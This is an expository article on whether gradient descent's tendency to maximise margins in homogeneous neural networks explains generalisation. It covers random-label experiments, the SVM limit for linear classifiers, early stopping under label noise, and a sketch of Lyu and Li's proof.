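# Margin maximisation by gradient descent in homogeneous neural networks, and whether it explains generalisation

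## Networks that fit their data exactly, and the question of which fit training picks

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps meant to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs match the labels of a training set. For a network that sorts photographs, the training set consists of photographs labelled with what they show. The goal is for the network to generalise, which means giving correct answers on photographs outside the training set. This is usually measured by its accuracy on a separate test set.

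Networks often have many more weights than training examples, and can then fit those examples in countless ways. Most of these fits predict new data badly, as Vardi (2022) notes in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*. Yet gradient descent, the standard training method, usually finds one that predicts well. One candidate explanation is that it drives networks towards a large margin, which is roughly the amount by which a network gets its least certain training example right. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved a theorem of this kind for a class of networks that includes many common designs. Whether the theorem explains generalisation is a separate and harder question.

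### What random labels rule out

Statistical learning theory, the classical account of generalisation, relies on limiting the set of functions that a learning method can return. If the set has low enough capacity that its functions cannot fit arbitrary data, then with high probability every function in it has about the same error rate on new data as on the training set, so a low training error is good evidence of a low error on new data.

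Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that ordinary image networks fall outside this account. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, with a class drawn at random, and trained on the result without changing any settings. A small Inception network (a type of image classifier) with about 1.65 million weights fitted the random labels perfectly, but scored 9.78% on new images, about what guessing gives. Trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training set and scored 85.75% on new images. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network got 95.20% of the random labels right, again without tuning.

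They also proved that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights is large enough to reproduce any labels on $n$ distinct examples of $d$ numbers each. Its hidden neurons are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. The construction orders the examples by projecting them onto a line, then sets each neuron's threshold just before one of them. The first example activates one neuron, the second activates two, and so on, so one can solve for the output weights one at a time.

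The random-label experiment rules out the possibility that training only ever reaches a small, well-behaved part of what the architecture can express, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. If the reachable set had low capacity, training error and test error would have to stay close together, so a network trained on random labels would have high training error, but in the experiment it fits those labels.

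Explicit regularisation, meaning terms or techniques added to training to discourage complicated solutions, does not fully explain why these networks generalise. When Zhang and colleagues switched off weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and random cropping of the images, the small Inception network lost about three points of test accuracy. On ImageNet accuracy fell by 18 points, to 59.80%, which is still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

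### Good and bad fits to the same labels

An *interpolator* is a parameter setting that classifies every training example correctly. Interpolators differ greatly in their accuracy on new examples when the training labels are true, although all are equally useless when the labels are random.

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, deliberately produced networks that fit their training data exactly but generalised poorly. They first trained a network on randomly labelled copies of the training images, with some pixels blanked out, and then trained it on the correct labels. They used plain stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small batch of examples. For ResNet18, an image classifier, training accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached 100% from both this start and a random one, but test accuracy was 56.0% from this start and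 84.8% from the random one. Fitting the correct labels moved the weights only about 0.2 from the bad start, on a relative scale on which ordinary training from random weights moves them about 0.95.

The *implicit bias* of a training algorithm is its tendency to reach some interpolators rather than others even though the loss does not require it. The experiment by Liu and colleagues gives reason not to treat this bias as a fixed property of the algorithm, because the result depended heavily on the starting point and on explicit regularisation. With weight decay and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), runs from the two starting points ended at 94.2% and 94.7%.

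### Homogeneous networks and their margins

To say anything exact about which interpolator training picks, theorists need networks with some mathematical structure. The structure that has proved most useful is a rule about scaling. Take a two-layer ReLU network with $k$ hidden neurons and no bias terms (constants added to a neuron's input or output):

$$\Phi(\theta; x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} v_j \max(0,\; w_j \cdot x)$$

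Here $x$ is the input, $w_j$ holds the incoming weights of neuron $j$, $v_j$ is its outgoing weight, and $\theta$ is the list of all the weights. The labels $y$ are $+1$ or $-1$, and the sign of $\Phi$ is the network's prediction.

Doubling every weight doubles each $w_j \cdot x$, and therefore each ReLU output. The outgoing weights also double, so each neuron contributes four times as much. For example, the contribution of a neuron with $w_j \cdot x = 0.5$ and $v_j = 3$ rises from 1.5 to $6 \times 1 = 6$. The network's output is multiplied by four for every input, which leaves its sign, and so every prediction, unchanged.

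A *homogeneous network* is one in which multiplying all parameters by any $c > 0$ multiplies the output by $c^L$, for some fixed number $L$, called the order. The network above has order 2, and a ReLU network without biases generally has an order equal to its number of layers. Convolutional and max-pooling layers keep the property. An output bias breaks it, because doubling all the parameters of the network above would double the bias but quadruple the rest of the output. Skip connections, which carry a signal past some of the layers, break it for the same reason, so the definition excludes ResNets and many other networks in common use.

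The loss matters too. An *exponential-type loss* falls exponentially as the network's output moves further onto the correct side, and never reaches zero. The simplest is the exponential loss itself,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-y_i \Phi(\theta; x_i)},$$

and the logistic and cross-entropy losses of everyday practice behave in the same way once the data are fitted. With such a loss, any interpolator of a homogeneous network can lower its loss just by growing. No finite setting of the weights is a minimum. The minimisers are "off at infinity", as Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, put it, and the length of the weight vector, its norm $\|\theta\|$, increases without end.

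Although the weights therefore have no limit, their direction can still have one, and the direction alone determines the predictions. *Directional convergence* means that $\theta(t)/\|\theta(t)\|$ tends to a limit while $\|\theta(t)\|$ goes to infinity. Gradient descent repeats the update $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta)$ with step size $\eta$. Many of the theorems concern *gradient flow*, which is gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps. It follows the smooth curve $d\theta/dt = -\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta)$, which is easier to analyse.

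The *margin* of a network on a training set is the smallest value of label times output, $\min_i y_i \Phi(\theta; x_i)$. It is positive exactly when the network is an interpolator. On its own it is a poor yardstick, because doubling the weights of a two-layer network quadruples it for free. The *normalised margin* removes this effect:

$$\bar\gamma(\theta) = \frac{\min_i y_i \Phi(\theta; x_i)}{\|\theta\|^{L}}$$

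Some arithmetic shows why an exponential-type loss might favour a large normalised margin. If label times output is 2 on one example and 3 on another, the first contributes $e \approx 2.7$ times as much to the loss. Doubling the weights of a two-layer network raises these values to 8 and 12, and the first example then contributes about 55 times as much. Doubling the weights again raises that ratio to nearly nine million. As the weights grow, the loss comes to depend almost entirely on the examples with the smallest margin, and these then determine the direction in which the weights move.

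### The max-margin problem and its KKT conditions

The *max-margin problem* is to find the shortest parameter vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i \Phi(\theta; x_i) \ge 1 \;\text{ for all } i$$

Finding the shortest parameter vector with margin at least 1 is the same as maximising the normalised margin. In a direction with normalised margin $\bar\gamma > 0$, the vector with margin exactly 1 has squared length $\bar\gamma^{-2/L}$, so the direction with the largest normalised margin gives the shortest vector.

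For nonlinear networks the constraints are far from convex, and a first-order method such as gradient descent cannot in general find the best solution. What one can hope for is a *KKT point*, a point that satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions. These extend the method of Lagrange multipliers to constraints that are inequalities. They require multipliers $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$, one for each training example, such that:

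1. $\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i y_i \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i)$. The parameter vector is a weighted sum of the directions in which each example's own margin grows fastest. In the two-layer network above, this makes the incoming weights of every neuron a combination of the training inputs that activate it.
2. $y_i \Phi(\theta; x_i) \ge 1$ for all $i$. Every example is on the correct side with the required margin.
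3. $\lambda_i \ge 0$ for all $i$. An example can enter the sum only in the direction that raises its own margin.
4. $\lambda_i = 0$ whenever $y_i \Phi(\theta; x_i) \ne 1$. Examples with margin to spare drop out of the sum, and only the hardest ones shape the solution.

(A ReLU has no gradient at the kink, where its input is zero. There the conditions allow any slope between 0 and 1.)

*On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) studies a case small enough to check by hand. The network is $\max(0, w_1 x + b_1) - \max(0, w_2 x + b_2)$, trained on two examples, $x = -1$ with label $-1$ and $x = 1$ with label $+1$. Since the output weights are fixed and the biases are in the first layer, the network is homogeneous of order 1. Once gradient flow has brought the average loss below one half, the direction of $(w_1, b_1, w_2, b_2)$ converges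 to that of $(0.5, 0.5, -0.5, 0.5)$. With these parameters, the output is 1 at $x = 1$ and $-1$ at $x = -1$, so both margins are 1. With a multiplier of 0.5 on each example, the example at $x = 1$ gives the first neuron's weight and bias, $0.5 \times (1, 1)$, and the example at $x = -1$ gives the second neuron's, $0.5 \times (-1, 1)$. The prediction changes sign at $x = 0$, halfway between the examples and as far as possible from both.

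For the max-margin problem, the KKT conditions are necessary for an optimum but not sufficient. In *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021) compare proving convergence to a KKT point with proving that an algorithm reaches a point with zero gradient, which may not be a minimum. They also found small ReLU networks in which training approaches a KKT point that is not even a local optimum.

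### Two claims that an explanation needs

Margins explain generalisation only if two claims hold. The first is that gradient descent reaches, or comes close to, KKT points of the max-margin problem within the training times used in practice. The second is that networks at such points generalise.

A theorem about the limit of infinite training does not settle the training claim. In the four-parameter network just described, Smorodinsky and colleagues proved that, for almost every starting point, the distance between the flip point and its ideal position shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$ after $t$ steps of gradient descent. At that rate, halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps.

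The claim that margin maximisation leads to good predictions needs some condition on the data, for instance that true labels allow a much larger normalised margin than random ones. Lyu and Li's theorem requires the training loss to fall below a threshold, but it places no condition on where the labels came from. A homogeneous network that has fitted random labels therefore also converges towards a KKT point of the margin-maximisation problem, yet it predicts no better than chance.

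Sterkenburg and colleagues think most accounts of implicit bias fall short at this step. In their view, researchers identify a property that training favours, such as a small norm, and call it simplicity instead of arguing that interpolators with this property predict well. Sterkenburg and colleagues do not accept the existing margin-based bounds on test error as that argument. Vardi is more hopeful about such bounds but unsure how tight they are.

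An older result gives some reason for caution about using a small norm to explain generalisation. In linear regression with more input features than examples, gradient descent started from zero finds the interpolator with the smallest norm. Every step adds multiples of training inputs to the weights, so the weights remain a combination of those inputs, and only one such combination fits the labels. Zhang and colleagues computed this minimum-norm solution for a kernel method, which amounts to linear regression on a very large set of features, using images of handwritten digits. Passing the images through a wavelet filter first raised the norm from about 220 to about 390 but lowered the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%. The comparison shows that the norm means little without knowledge of the data used to compute it, but it does not show that a small norm is a bad guide within one representation,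 because the two norms belong to different representations of the images.

The bad ResNet18 of Liu and colleagues illustrates the difference between the two claims. ResNets are not homogeneous, so the theorem does not cover it. But suppose a homogeneous network also had perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy after a bad start. The theorem holds for every starting point from which training fits the data, so this network would be heading for a KKT point. Either it was still far from that point when training stopped, in which case the training claim fails in practice, or the point itself generalises badly, in which case the prediction claim fails. Each of the nine cases below bears on one or both claims.

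## Linear classifiers: gradient descent finds the support vector machine, slowly

A linear classifier predicts the sign of $w \cdot x$, where $x$ is the input and $w$ holds one weight for each input feature. It is a homogeneous network of order 1, and theorists understand its training better than that of any other. Its max-margin problem is convex and has exactly one solution, so there are no bad KKT points to get stuck at. That solution is the *hard-margin support vector machine* (SVM), a standard classifier much older than the theory of implicit bias. Its decision boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. (The boundary here passes through the origin. Appending a constant 1 to every input frees it to move, but the solution then also favours a small intercept, which the usual SVM does not.)

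### The limit and the rate

Suppose that the training data are *linearly separable*, meaning that some $w$ classifies every example correctly. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on an exponential-type loss then follows

$$w(t) = \hat w \ln t + \rho(t),$$

where $t$ counts the steps and $\hat w$ is the SVM solution, whose margin is exactly 1. For almost every dataset the residual $\rho(t)$ stays bounded, and in the exceptional cases it grows no faster than $\ln \ln t$. The length of $w$ therefore grows like $\ln t$, and its direction converges to that of $\hat w$. This holds from any starting point and for any sufficiently small step size. With the squared loss, by contrast, the limit depends on where training starts.

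The formula also gives the rate at which the direction converges. The residual shrinks like $1/\ln t$ relative to the growing term, so the error in the direction shrinks at the same rate, as does the gap between the normalised margin and its maximum. The training loss falls much faster, like $1/t$, so it has to become exponentially small before the direction is accurate.

Soudry and colleagues used a single training example, $x = (1, 0)$ with label $+1$, to show that the rate cannot be better in general. Gradient flow changes only the first weight, which grows like $\ln t$. The second weight keeps its starting value, so its effect on the direction fades only as the first weight grows.

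### Why the hardest examples take over

As the earlier arithmetic suggested, the examples with the smallest margin come to dominate the loss as the weights grow. For a linear classifier one can follow what this does to the weights. With the exponential loss, each step of gradient descent adds

$$\eta \sum_i e^{-y_i w \cdot x_i}\, y_i x_i$$

to the weights. Every example contributes its own label-times-input vector, multiplied by its own loss.

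Once $w$ is close to $\hat w \ln t$, an example with margin $m$ under $\hat w$ has loss roughly $e^{-m \ln t} = t^{-m}$. The examples with the smallest margin, $m = 1$, are the *support vectors*. Their losses fall like $1/t$, more slowly than those of all other examples.

Over many steps, contributions of size $1/t$ add up to about $\ln t$, which grows without limit, while contributions of size $t^{-m}$ with $m > 1$ have a finite sum. The easier examples can therefore move the weights only a bounded distance, and their effect is included in $\rho(t)$ along with that of the starting point. The part of $w$ that keeps growing is a combination of support vectors with non-negative coefficients, as the KKT conditions require. Because the SVM problem is convex, only its solution satisfies those conditions.

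This sketch assumes that the direction has a limit. To prove that it does, Soudry and colleagues substituted the formula for $w(t)$ into the update rule. The growth of $\hat w \ln t$ cancels the leading part of each gradient step, and for almost every dataset the remainder is small enough that $\rho(t)$ stays bounded.

The exponential tail of the loss is essential. If the loss fell like a power of the margin, doubling the weights would shrink every example's contribution by the same factor, so the easy examples would never become negligible and gradient descent would not converge to the max-margin direction.

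### An exactly solvable example

Take two training examples whose label-times-input vectors are $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The exponential loss is $e^{-2w_1} + e^{-w_2}$, and gradient flow gives one separate equation for each weight:

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = 2e^{-2w_1}, \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = e^{-w_2}.$$

Starting from zero, the solutions are

$$w_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 + 4t), \qquad w_2 = \ln(1 + t).$$

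The SVM constraints are $2w_1 \ge 1$ and $w_2 \ge 1$, so the shortest solution is $\hat w = (\tfrac12, 1)$, whose ratio $w_1/w_2$ is 1/2. Gradient flow approaches this ratio as follows.

| Time $t$ | $w_1/w_2$ | Angle from the SVM direction | Normalised margin, as a share of the maximum | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| just after 0 | 2 | 36.9° | 50% | 2 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 6.4° | 94% | 0.012 |
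| $10^6$ | 0.55 | 2.3° | 98% | $1.25 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| $10^{12}$ | 0.53 | 1.1° | 99% | $1.25 \times 10^{-12}$ |

Both examples start with a loss of 1, so the flow first moves in the direction of their sum, $(2, 1)$. This favours the first example, whose vector is twice as long. Its loss then falls faster, as $1/(1+4t)$ against $1/(1+t)$ for the second, and the ratio of the two losses approaches 1 to 4. The SVM solution combines the examples in the same ratio: $\tfrac14 (2,0) + 1\,(0,1) = (\tfrac12, 1)$.

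For large $t$ the weights are close to $\hat w \ln t + (\ln 2, 0)$, so the first weight never loses its head start. The ratio is about $\tfrac12 + 0.69/\ln t$, which falls to 0.51 only at about $t = 10^{30}$.

Still, most of the turning happens early. The angle falls from 37° to 6° by $t = 100$, and the margin is then already within 6% of its maximum. *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (Bao, 2026) found the same pattern in simulations and proved that a rough alignment with the SVM direction comes much sooner than the asymptotic rate suggests. But for inputs of length at most 1 and a largest possible normalised margin of $\gamma$, the guarantee typically covers alignment only up to a cosine of about $\sqrt\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.04$, that is a cosine of 0.2, or an angle of 78°.

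Gradient descent is slow because its steps shrink along with the loss. Normalised gradient descent, which divides each step by the length of the gradient, shrinks the margin gap at a rate of $1/t$ instead of $1/\ln t$, according to the review of earlier results in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026). Plain gradient descent is just as slow in some non-linear networks, including the four-parameter ReLU network of Smorodinsky and colleagues.

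### Longer training and new data

Soudry and colleagues took their theorem as a reason to keep training after the classifier has fitted the data, because the margin is still growing and so accuracy on new data may still improve. They also warned against using the loss on a validation set (examples held out to monitor training) to decide when to stop. If the SVM solution misclassifies even one validation example, the validation loss rises at least like $\ln t$, because the growing weights push the output on that example further to the wrong side. This happens even if the share of misclassified examples is falling.

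They observed this combination in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The run is good evidence that validation loss can rise without predictions getting worse, but much weaker evidence that a growing margin improves accuracy, because nearly all of the improvement came before the network had fitted the training set. At epoch 400, when the network still misclassified 0.07% of the training examples, the validation error was already 9.1%. Between epochs 2,000 and 4,000, with no training errors left, it fell only from 8.92% to 8.9%.

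### Stopping early when labels are noisy

When some training labels are wrong, the classifier that gradient descent converges to may be worse than one it reaches earlier in training.

*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies a setting where this happens. The inputs are Gaussian, and an input $x$ has label $+1$ with probability $1/(1 + e^{-w^* \cdot x})$, for a fixed vector $w^*$ unknown to the learner. The signal is weak enough that even $w^*$, the best possible classifier, gets a constant fraction of new examples wrong. But the inputs have at least as many dimensions as there are training examples, so the training data are linearly separable. In the limit, gradient descent therefore fits every training label, including those that $w^*$ gets wrong.

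Wu and colleagues proved that, for every problem of this kind, gradient descent with a well-chosen stopping time is *consistent*, meaning that its error rate approaches that of $w^*$ as the training set grows. It is also *calibrated*, meaning that its predicted probabilities, $1/(1 + e^{-w \cdot x})$, approach the true ones. In the simpler case, where $w^*$ has finite length, training stops at the first step where the training loss is no higher than that of $w^*$. Until the step before that, the weights are no further from $w^*$ than their starting point, zero. The final weights are therefore at most about twice as long as $w^*$, which limits how much better the classifier can do on the training data than on new data.

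This stopping rule depends on $w^*$, which is unknown in practice, so the result shows that a good stopping time exists without giving a way to find it. One would have to look for it with validation data.

If training never stops, the weights keep growing and almost every predicted probability tends to 0 or 1, although the true probabilities lie in between. Wu and colleagues proved that the calibration error then stays above a positive constant and that the expected logistic loss on new data goes to infinity. Both failures come from the growing norm of the weights rather than from the max-margin direction, since scaling up $w^*$ without end would cause them too. Shrinking the final weight vector would make the loss finite again without changing any predicted label.

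The error rate does not depend on the length of $w$, which makes it a better test of the direction. For this, Wu and colleagues proved a lower bound that applies to every linear interpolator, the SVM included. It covers problems with $n$ examples in about $d = n \ln n$ dimensions, where the signal lies in only a few of them. The argument is geometric, and it is easiest to follow after rescaling the inputs so that they vary equally in all directions:

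1. A classifier that uses only the signal directions gets a constant fraction of the training labels clearly wrong, because the labels are noisy.
2. An interpolator has to correct these examples using the remaining directions, which carry no information about the label. Relative to its weight in the signal directions, it needs an amount of weight there of order at least $\sqrt{n/d}$.
3. The extra weight tilts the classifier away from $w^*$. The resulting excess error (the error rate above that of $w^*$) is at least of the order of the tilt squared, which is $n/d$, or $1/\ln n$ here.

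Wu and colleagues state a stronger bound, of order $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$, but their proof does not support it, because one step treats $1 - 1/\sqrt{1+x}$ as order $\sqrt{x}$ for small $x$, when it is order $x$. *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (Buna, Liu and Rebeschini, 2026) derives the weaker rate for a related problem, without assuming that the signal lies in a few dimensions.

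The conclusion still holds after the correction. Halving a bound of $1/\ln n$ requires squaring the number of examples, for instance from a thousand to a million, so an interpolator needs exponentially many examples to reach a small excess error. Gradient descent with early stopping needs only polynomially many, under mild conditions. In a simulation by Wu and colleagues with 1,000 examples in 2,000 dimensions, the excess error was small at a suitable stopping time and grew once gradient descent began to fit all the labels.

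Buna and colleagues studied inputs that form two Gaussian clusters, with each label flipped with a fixed probability. If the variance of the inputs falls quickly from one direction to the next, no method can improve on stopped gradient descent by more than a constant factor in the worst case. When the variance falls exponentially, for example, the excess error of the stopped classifier is of order $\ln n / n$, while that of any linear interpolator in about $n \ln n$ dimensions is at least of order $1/\ln n$. Their stopping time also depends on the unknown $w^*$, but only through its length.

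The lower bounds hold for all linear interpolators, so in these problems fitting the noisy labels does damage that no preference for one interpolator over another, including a preference for large margins, can undo. The bounds shrink as $d/n$ grows, so benign overfitting (fitting wrong labels and still predicting nearly as well as possible) remains possible when the dimension is very high. Wu and colleagues therefore regard their results as compatible with earlier proofs that the SVM overfits benignly under certain conditions.

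### Cases where fitting the noise does no harm

Early stopping does not always help when labels are noisy. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained image classifiers on 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels, plus 1,400 cars randomly labelled cat or dog, and tested them on new cats and dogs. Smaller and shallower networks became less accurate on the test images as they fitted the random labels. Larger, deeper networks reached their best test accuracy after fitting all the cars, and early stopping brought no visible gain. The result was similar when randomly labelled cats and dogs replaced the cars, and when training used cross-entropy loss and data augmentation.

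Boncoraglio and Zdeborová found a solvable model with the same behaviour. It uses the squared loss, so the weights converge to a finite limit and there is no max-margin direction. It still shows how fitting noise can be harmless. Some of the labels follow a linear rule and the rest are random. The classifier is a kernel method with a linear part, which learns the rule, and a non-linear part. In high dimensions the non-linear part works almost like a separate memory for each training example, so it can fit a random label with hardly any effect on predictions for other inputs.

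The non-linear part also regularises the linear part, which ends training as the solution to least squares with a penalty on large weights. The relative size of the non-linear part sets the strength of the penalty. If the non-linear part is too small, the test error eventually rises and early stopping helps. If it is larger, the test error keeps falling until the classifier fits the training data exactly. At the boundary between these two cases, the fully trained classifier has a lower test error than any other kernel in the family at any stopping time. The kernel in this model is fixed in advance, however, and Boncoraglio and Zdeborová leave open how a deep network could learn features with the same balance.

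## Homogeneous networks: the theorem of Lyu and Li

In a deeper network, the weights of different layers multiply one another, so the max-margin problem is no longer convex, and convexity is what made the linear case simple. Lyu and Li showed that much of the linear result still holds, and that it mainly requires the scaling rule.

### Assumptions and results

The theorem for gradient flow makes four assumptions.

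1. For each input, the output is a locally Lipschitz function of the weights (its slope is bounded in any small region) and obeys a chain rule. Almost every network in use meets this condition, including those with ReLUs and max-pooling.
2. The network is homogeneous, of some order $L > 0$.
3. The loss is of exponential type.
4. At some time $t_0$ the training loss, summed over the examples, is below a threshold. This is 1 for the exponential loss and $\ln 2$ for the logistic loss.

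The threshold ensures that the network classifies every training example correctly. Let $q_i = y_i \Phi(\theta; x_i)$ be the margin on example $i$. If the sum of all the $e^{-q_i}$ is below 1, then each term is below 1, so every $q_i$ is positive. But a network can classify all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 correctly and still be well above the threshold, because the average loss per image has to fall below 1/50,000. The theorem does not require the network to have any particular width.

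The normalised margin can go down for short periods during training. Lyu and Li therefore worked with a smoothed version, which for the exponential loss is

$$\tilde\gamma(\theta) = \frac{\ln \frac{1}{\mathcal{L}(\theta)}}{\|\theta\|^L}.$$

The numerator is a soft minimum of the margins. With $n$ examples, the loss lies between $e^{-q_{\min}}$ and $n e^{-q_{\min}}$, so $\tilde\gamma$ is below the true normalised margin $\bar\gamma$ by at most $\ln n / \|\theta\|^L$. This gap shrinks to zero as the weights grow.

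From time $t_0$ on, gradient flow has three properties:

- The smoothed margin $\tilde\gamma$ never decreases, and it strictly increases whenever the direction of the weights is changing.
- Every limit direction is the direction of a KKT point of the max-margin problem. (A limit direction is one that $\theta/\|\theta\|$ comes arbitrarily close to at arbitrarily late times.)
- The loss goes to zero in proportion to $1/\big(t (\ln t)^{2-2/L}\big)$, and the norm grows in proportion to $(\ln t)^{1/L}$, up to constant factors.

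For $L = 1$ these are the linear classifier's rates, $1/t$ and $\ln t$. The norm grows more slowly in a deeper network.

All this holds for ReLU networks, but only under gradient flow. For gradient descent with steps of finite size, Lyu and Li proved the same three properties (with a slightly different smoothed margin) if the output is twice continuously differentiable in the weights, except where the weights are all zero. This rules out ReLU networks, because a ReLU has a kink, but allows activations such as $x^2$ or a ReLU raised to a power above 2. The step size may be a small constant or grow almost as fast as one over the loss.

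For smooth networks, a limit direction $\bar\theta$ is also the support vector machine (SVM) direction when the gradient $\nabla_\theta \Phi(\bar\theta; x)$ is used as the feature vector of each input $x$. Since these features depend on $\bar\theta$, this is a consistency condition that several directions can meet.

### A model with two parameters

Consider the model $f(x) = u_1^2 x_1 + u_2^2 x_2$, which is homogeneous of order 2, and a single training example $(2, 1)$ with label $+1$. The margin is $q = 2u_1^2 + u_2^2$ and the exponential loss is $e^{-q}$. Gradient flow obeys

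$$\frac{du_1}{dt} = 4u_1 e^{-q}, \qquad \frac{du_2}{dt} = 2u_2 e^{-q}.$$

In relative terms $u_1$ grows twice as fast as $u_2$, so a run that starts at $(1, 1)$ keeps $u_1 = u_2^2$ throughout. With only one example the smoothed and the true normalised margin coincide, and both equal

$$\frac{2u_1^2 + u_2^2}{u_1^2 + u_2^2} = 2 - \frac{1}{1 + u_2^2}.$$

| $(u_1, u_2)$ | Loss | Normalised margin | Angle from the limit direction | Angle between weights and velocity |
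|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | $e^{-3}$ | 1.5 | 45° | 18.4° |
| (4, 2) | $e^{-36}$ | 1.8 | 26.6° | 12.5° |
| (9, 3) | $e^{-171}$ | 1.9 | 18.4° | 9.0° |

The margin tends to 2, its largest possible value, and the direction tends to $(1, 0)$. The loss has to become absurdly small along the way: at $e^{-171}$, or about $5 \times 10^{-75}$, the weights still point 18° away from their limit. (The direction $(0, 1)$ also belongs to a KKT point, with a margin of only 1, but gradient flow ends there only if $u_1$ starts at exactly zero.)

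The model is also a linear classifier with weights $w = (u_1^2, u_2^2)$. These go from $(1, 1)$ through $(16, 4)$ and $(81, 9)$ towards the direction $(1, 0)$, so in the limit the classifier ignores the second feature. Gradient descent on $w$ itself would have ended at the SVM direction, $(2, 1)$. The directions differ because the squared length of $u$ is $w_1 + w_2$, so minimising it minimises the *sum* of the weights, whereas the SVM minimises the sum of their squares. For a given margin, the sum is smallest when all the weight is on the stronger feature. The two classifiers could represent the same function, but the parametrisation determines which margin training maximises. Whether that margin is useful depends on the data. Ignoring the weaker features is sensible if only a few features matter, but may not be otherwise.

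### The proof

The argument for gradient flow with the exponential loss is short if we ignore the technicalities at the kinks. We write $\rho$ for the norm $\|\theta\|$ and $\varphi$ for the angle between the weights $\theta$ and their velocity $d\theta/dt$.

Homogeneity means that $q_i(c\theta) = c^L q_i(\theta)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $c$ and setting $c = 1$ gives Euler's identity for homogeneous functions:

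$$\langle \nabla q_i(\theta), \theta \rangle = L\, q_i(\theta).$$

The velocity under gradient flow is $\sum_i e^{-q_i} \nabla q_i$. Taking its inner product with $\theta$ and applying Euler's identity shows how fast the norm grows:

$$\rho \frac{d\rho}{dt} = L \sum_i e^{-q_i} q_i \;\ge\; L\, \mathcal{L} \ln\frac{1}{\mathcal{L}}.$$

The inequality holds because no term $e^{-q_i}$ can exceed the loss, so every $q_i$ is at least $\ln(1/\mathcal{L})$. Once the loss is below 1, the right-hand side is positive, and the norm grows from then on.

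Now split the velocity into a radial part, which points along $\theta$ and changes only its length, and a tangential part at right angles to it, which changes only its direction. The radial speed is $d\rho/dt$, and the tangential speed is $\tan\varphi$ times as large. Gradient flow lowers the loss at a rate equal to its squared speed, so by Pythagoras

$$-\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dt} = \left(\frac{d\rho}{dt}\right)^2 (1 + \tan^2\varphi).$$

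Divide both sides by $\mathcal{L} \ln(1/\mathcal{L})$. The left-hand side becomes the growth rate of $\ln\ln(1/\mathcal{L})$. On the right, the bound on the growth of the norm says that the divisor is at most $(\rho/L)\, d\rho/dt$, which gives

$$\frac{d}{dt} \ln\ln\frac{1}{\mathcal{L}} \;\ge\; L\,(1 + \tan^2\varphi)\, \frac{d}{dt}\ln\rho.$$

The logarithm of the smoothed margin is $\ln\ln(1/\mathcal{L}) - L\ln\rho$. Subtracting $L\, d\ln\rho/dt$ from both sides therefore leaves

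$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\tilde\gamma \;\ge\; L \tan^2\varphi \;\frac{d}{dt}\ln\rho.$$

This is the central inequality of the proof. Growth in the norm of the parameter vector alone never lowers the smoothed margin, and any change in the vector's direction raises it. In the two-parameter model, the inequality holds with equality. At the start $\tan^2\varphi = 1/9$, so a 1% increase in the norm comes with an increase of about 0.22% in the margin.

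Because $\tilde\gamma$ never drops below its value at $t_0$, $\rho^L$ is at most a constant times $\ln(1/\mathcal{L})$. Together with the formulas for the norm and the loss, this bound implies that the loss falls at a rate of at least a constant times $\mathcal{L}^2 (\ln(1/\mathcal{L}))^{2-2/L}$. Integrating gives the upper bound on the loss. The matching lower bound uses the fact that the gradient of each $q_i$ grows no faster than $\rho^{L-1}$.

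The remaining step is the link to KKT points. The first KKT condition requires $\theta$ to be a combination of the gradients $\nabla q_i$ with non-negative coefficients. The velocity is such a combination, with coefficients $e^{-q_i}$, so the condition would hold if the weights and the velocity pointed in the same direction. When their directions are close, the condition holds approximately. After rescaling $\theta$ so that its margin is 1, Lyu and Li bounded the error by a constant times $\sqrt{1 - \cos\varphi}$. The condition that easy examples have zero coefficients holds up to an error of order $1/\ln(1/\mathcal{L})$, which vanishes as the loss goes to zero.

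So the question is whether $\varphi$ becomes small. The smoothed margin cannot exceed the largest margin of any weight vector of length 1, so its logarithm can rise only by a finite amount in total. Integrating the central inequality gives

$$\int_{t_0}^{\infty} \tan^2\varphi \; d\ln\rho \;\le\; \frac{1}{L} \ln\frac{\tilde\gamma_\infty}{\tilde\gamma(t_0)},$$

where $\tilde\gamma_\infty$ is the limit of the smoothed margin. Since $\ln\rho$ grows without end, $\varphi$ must be small for most of that growth.

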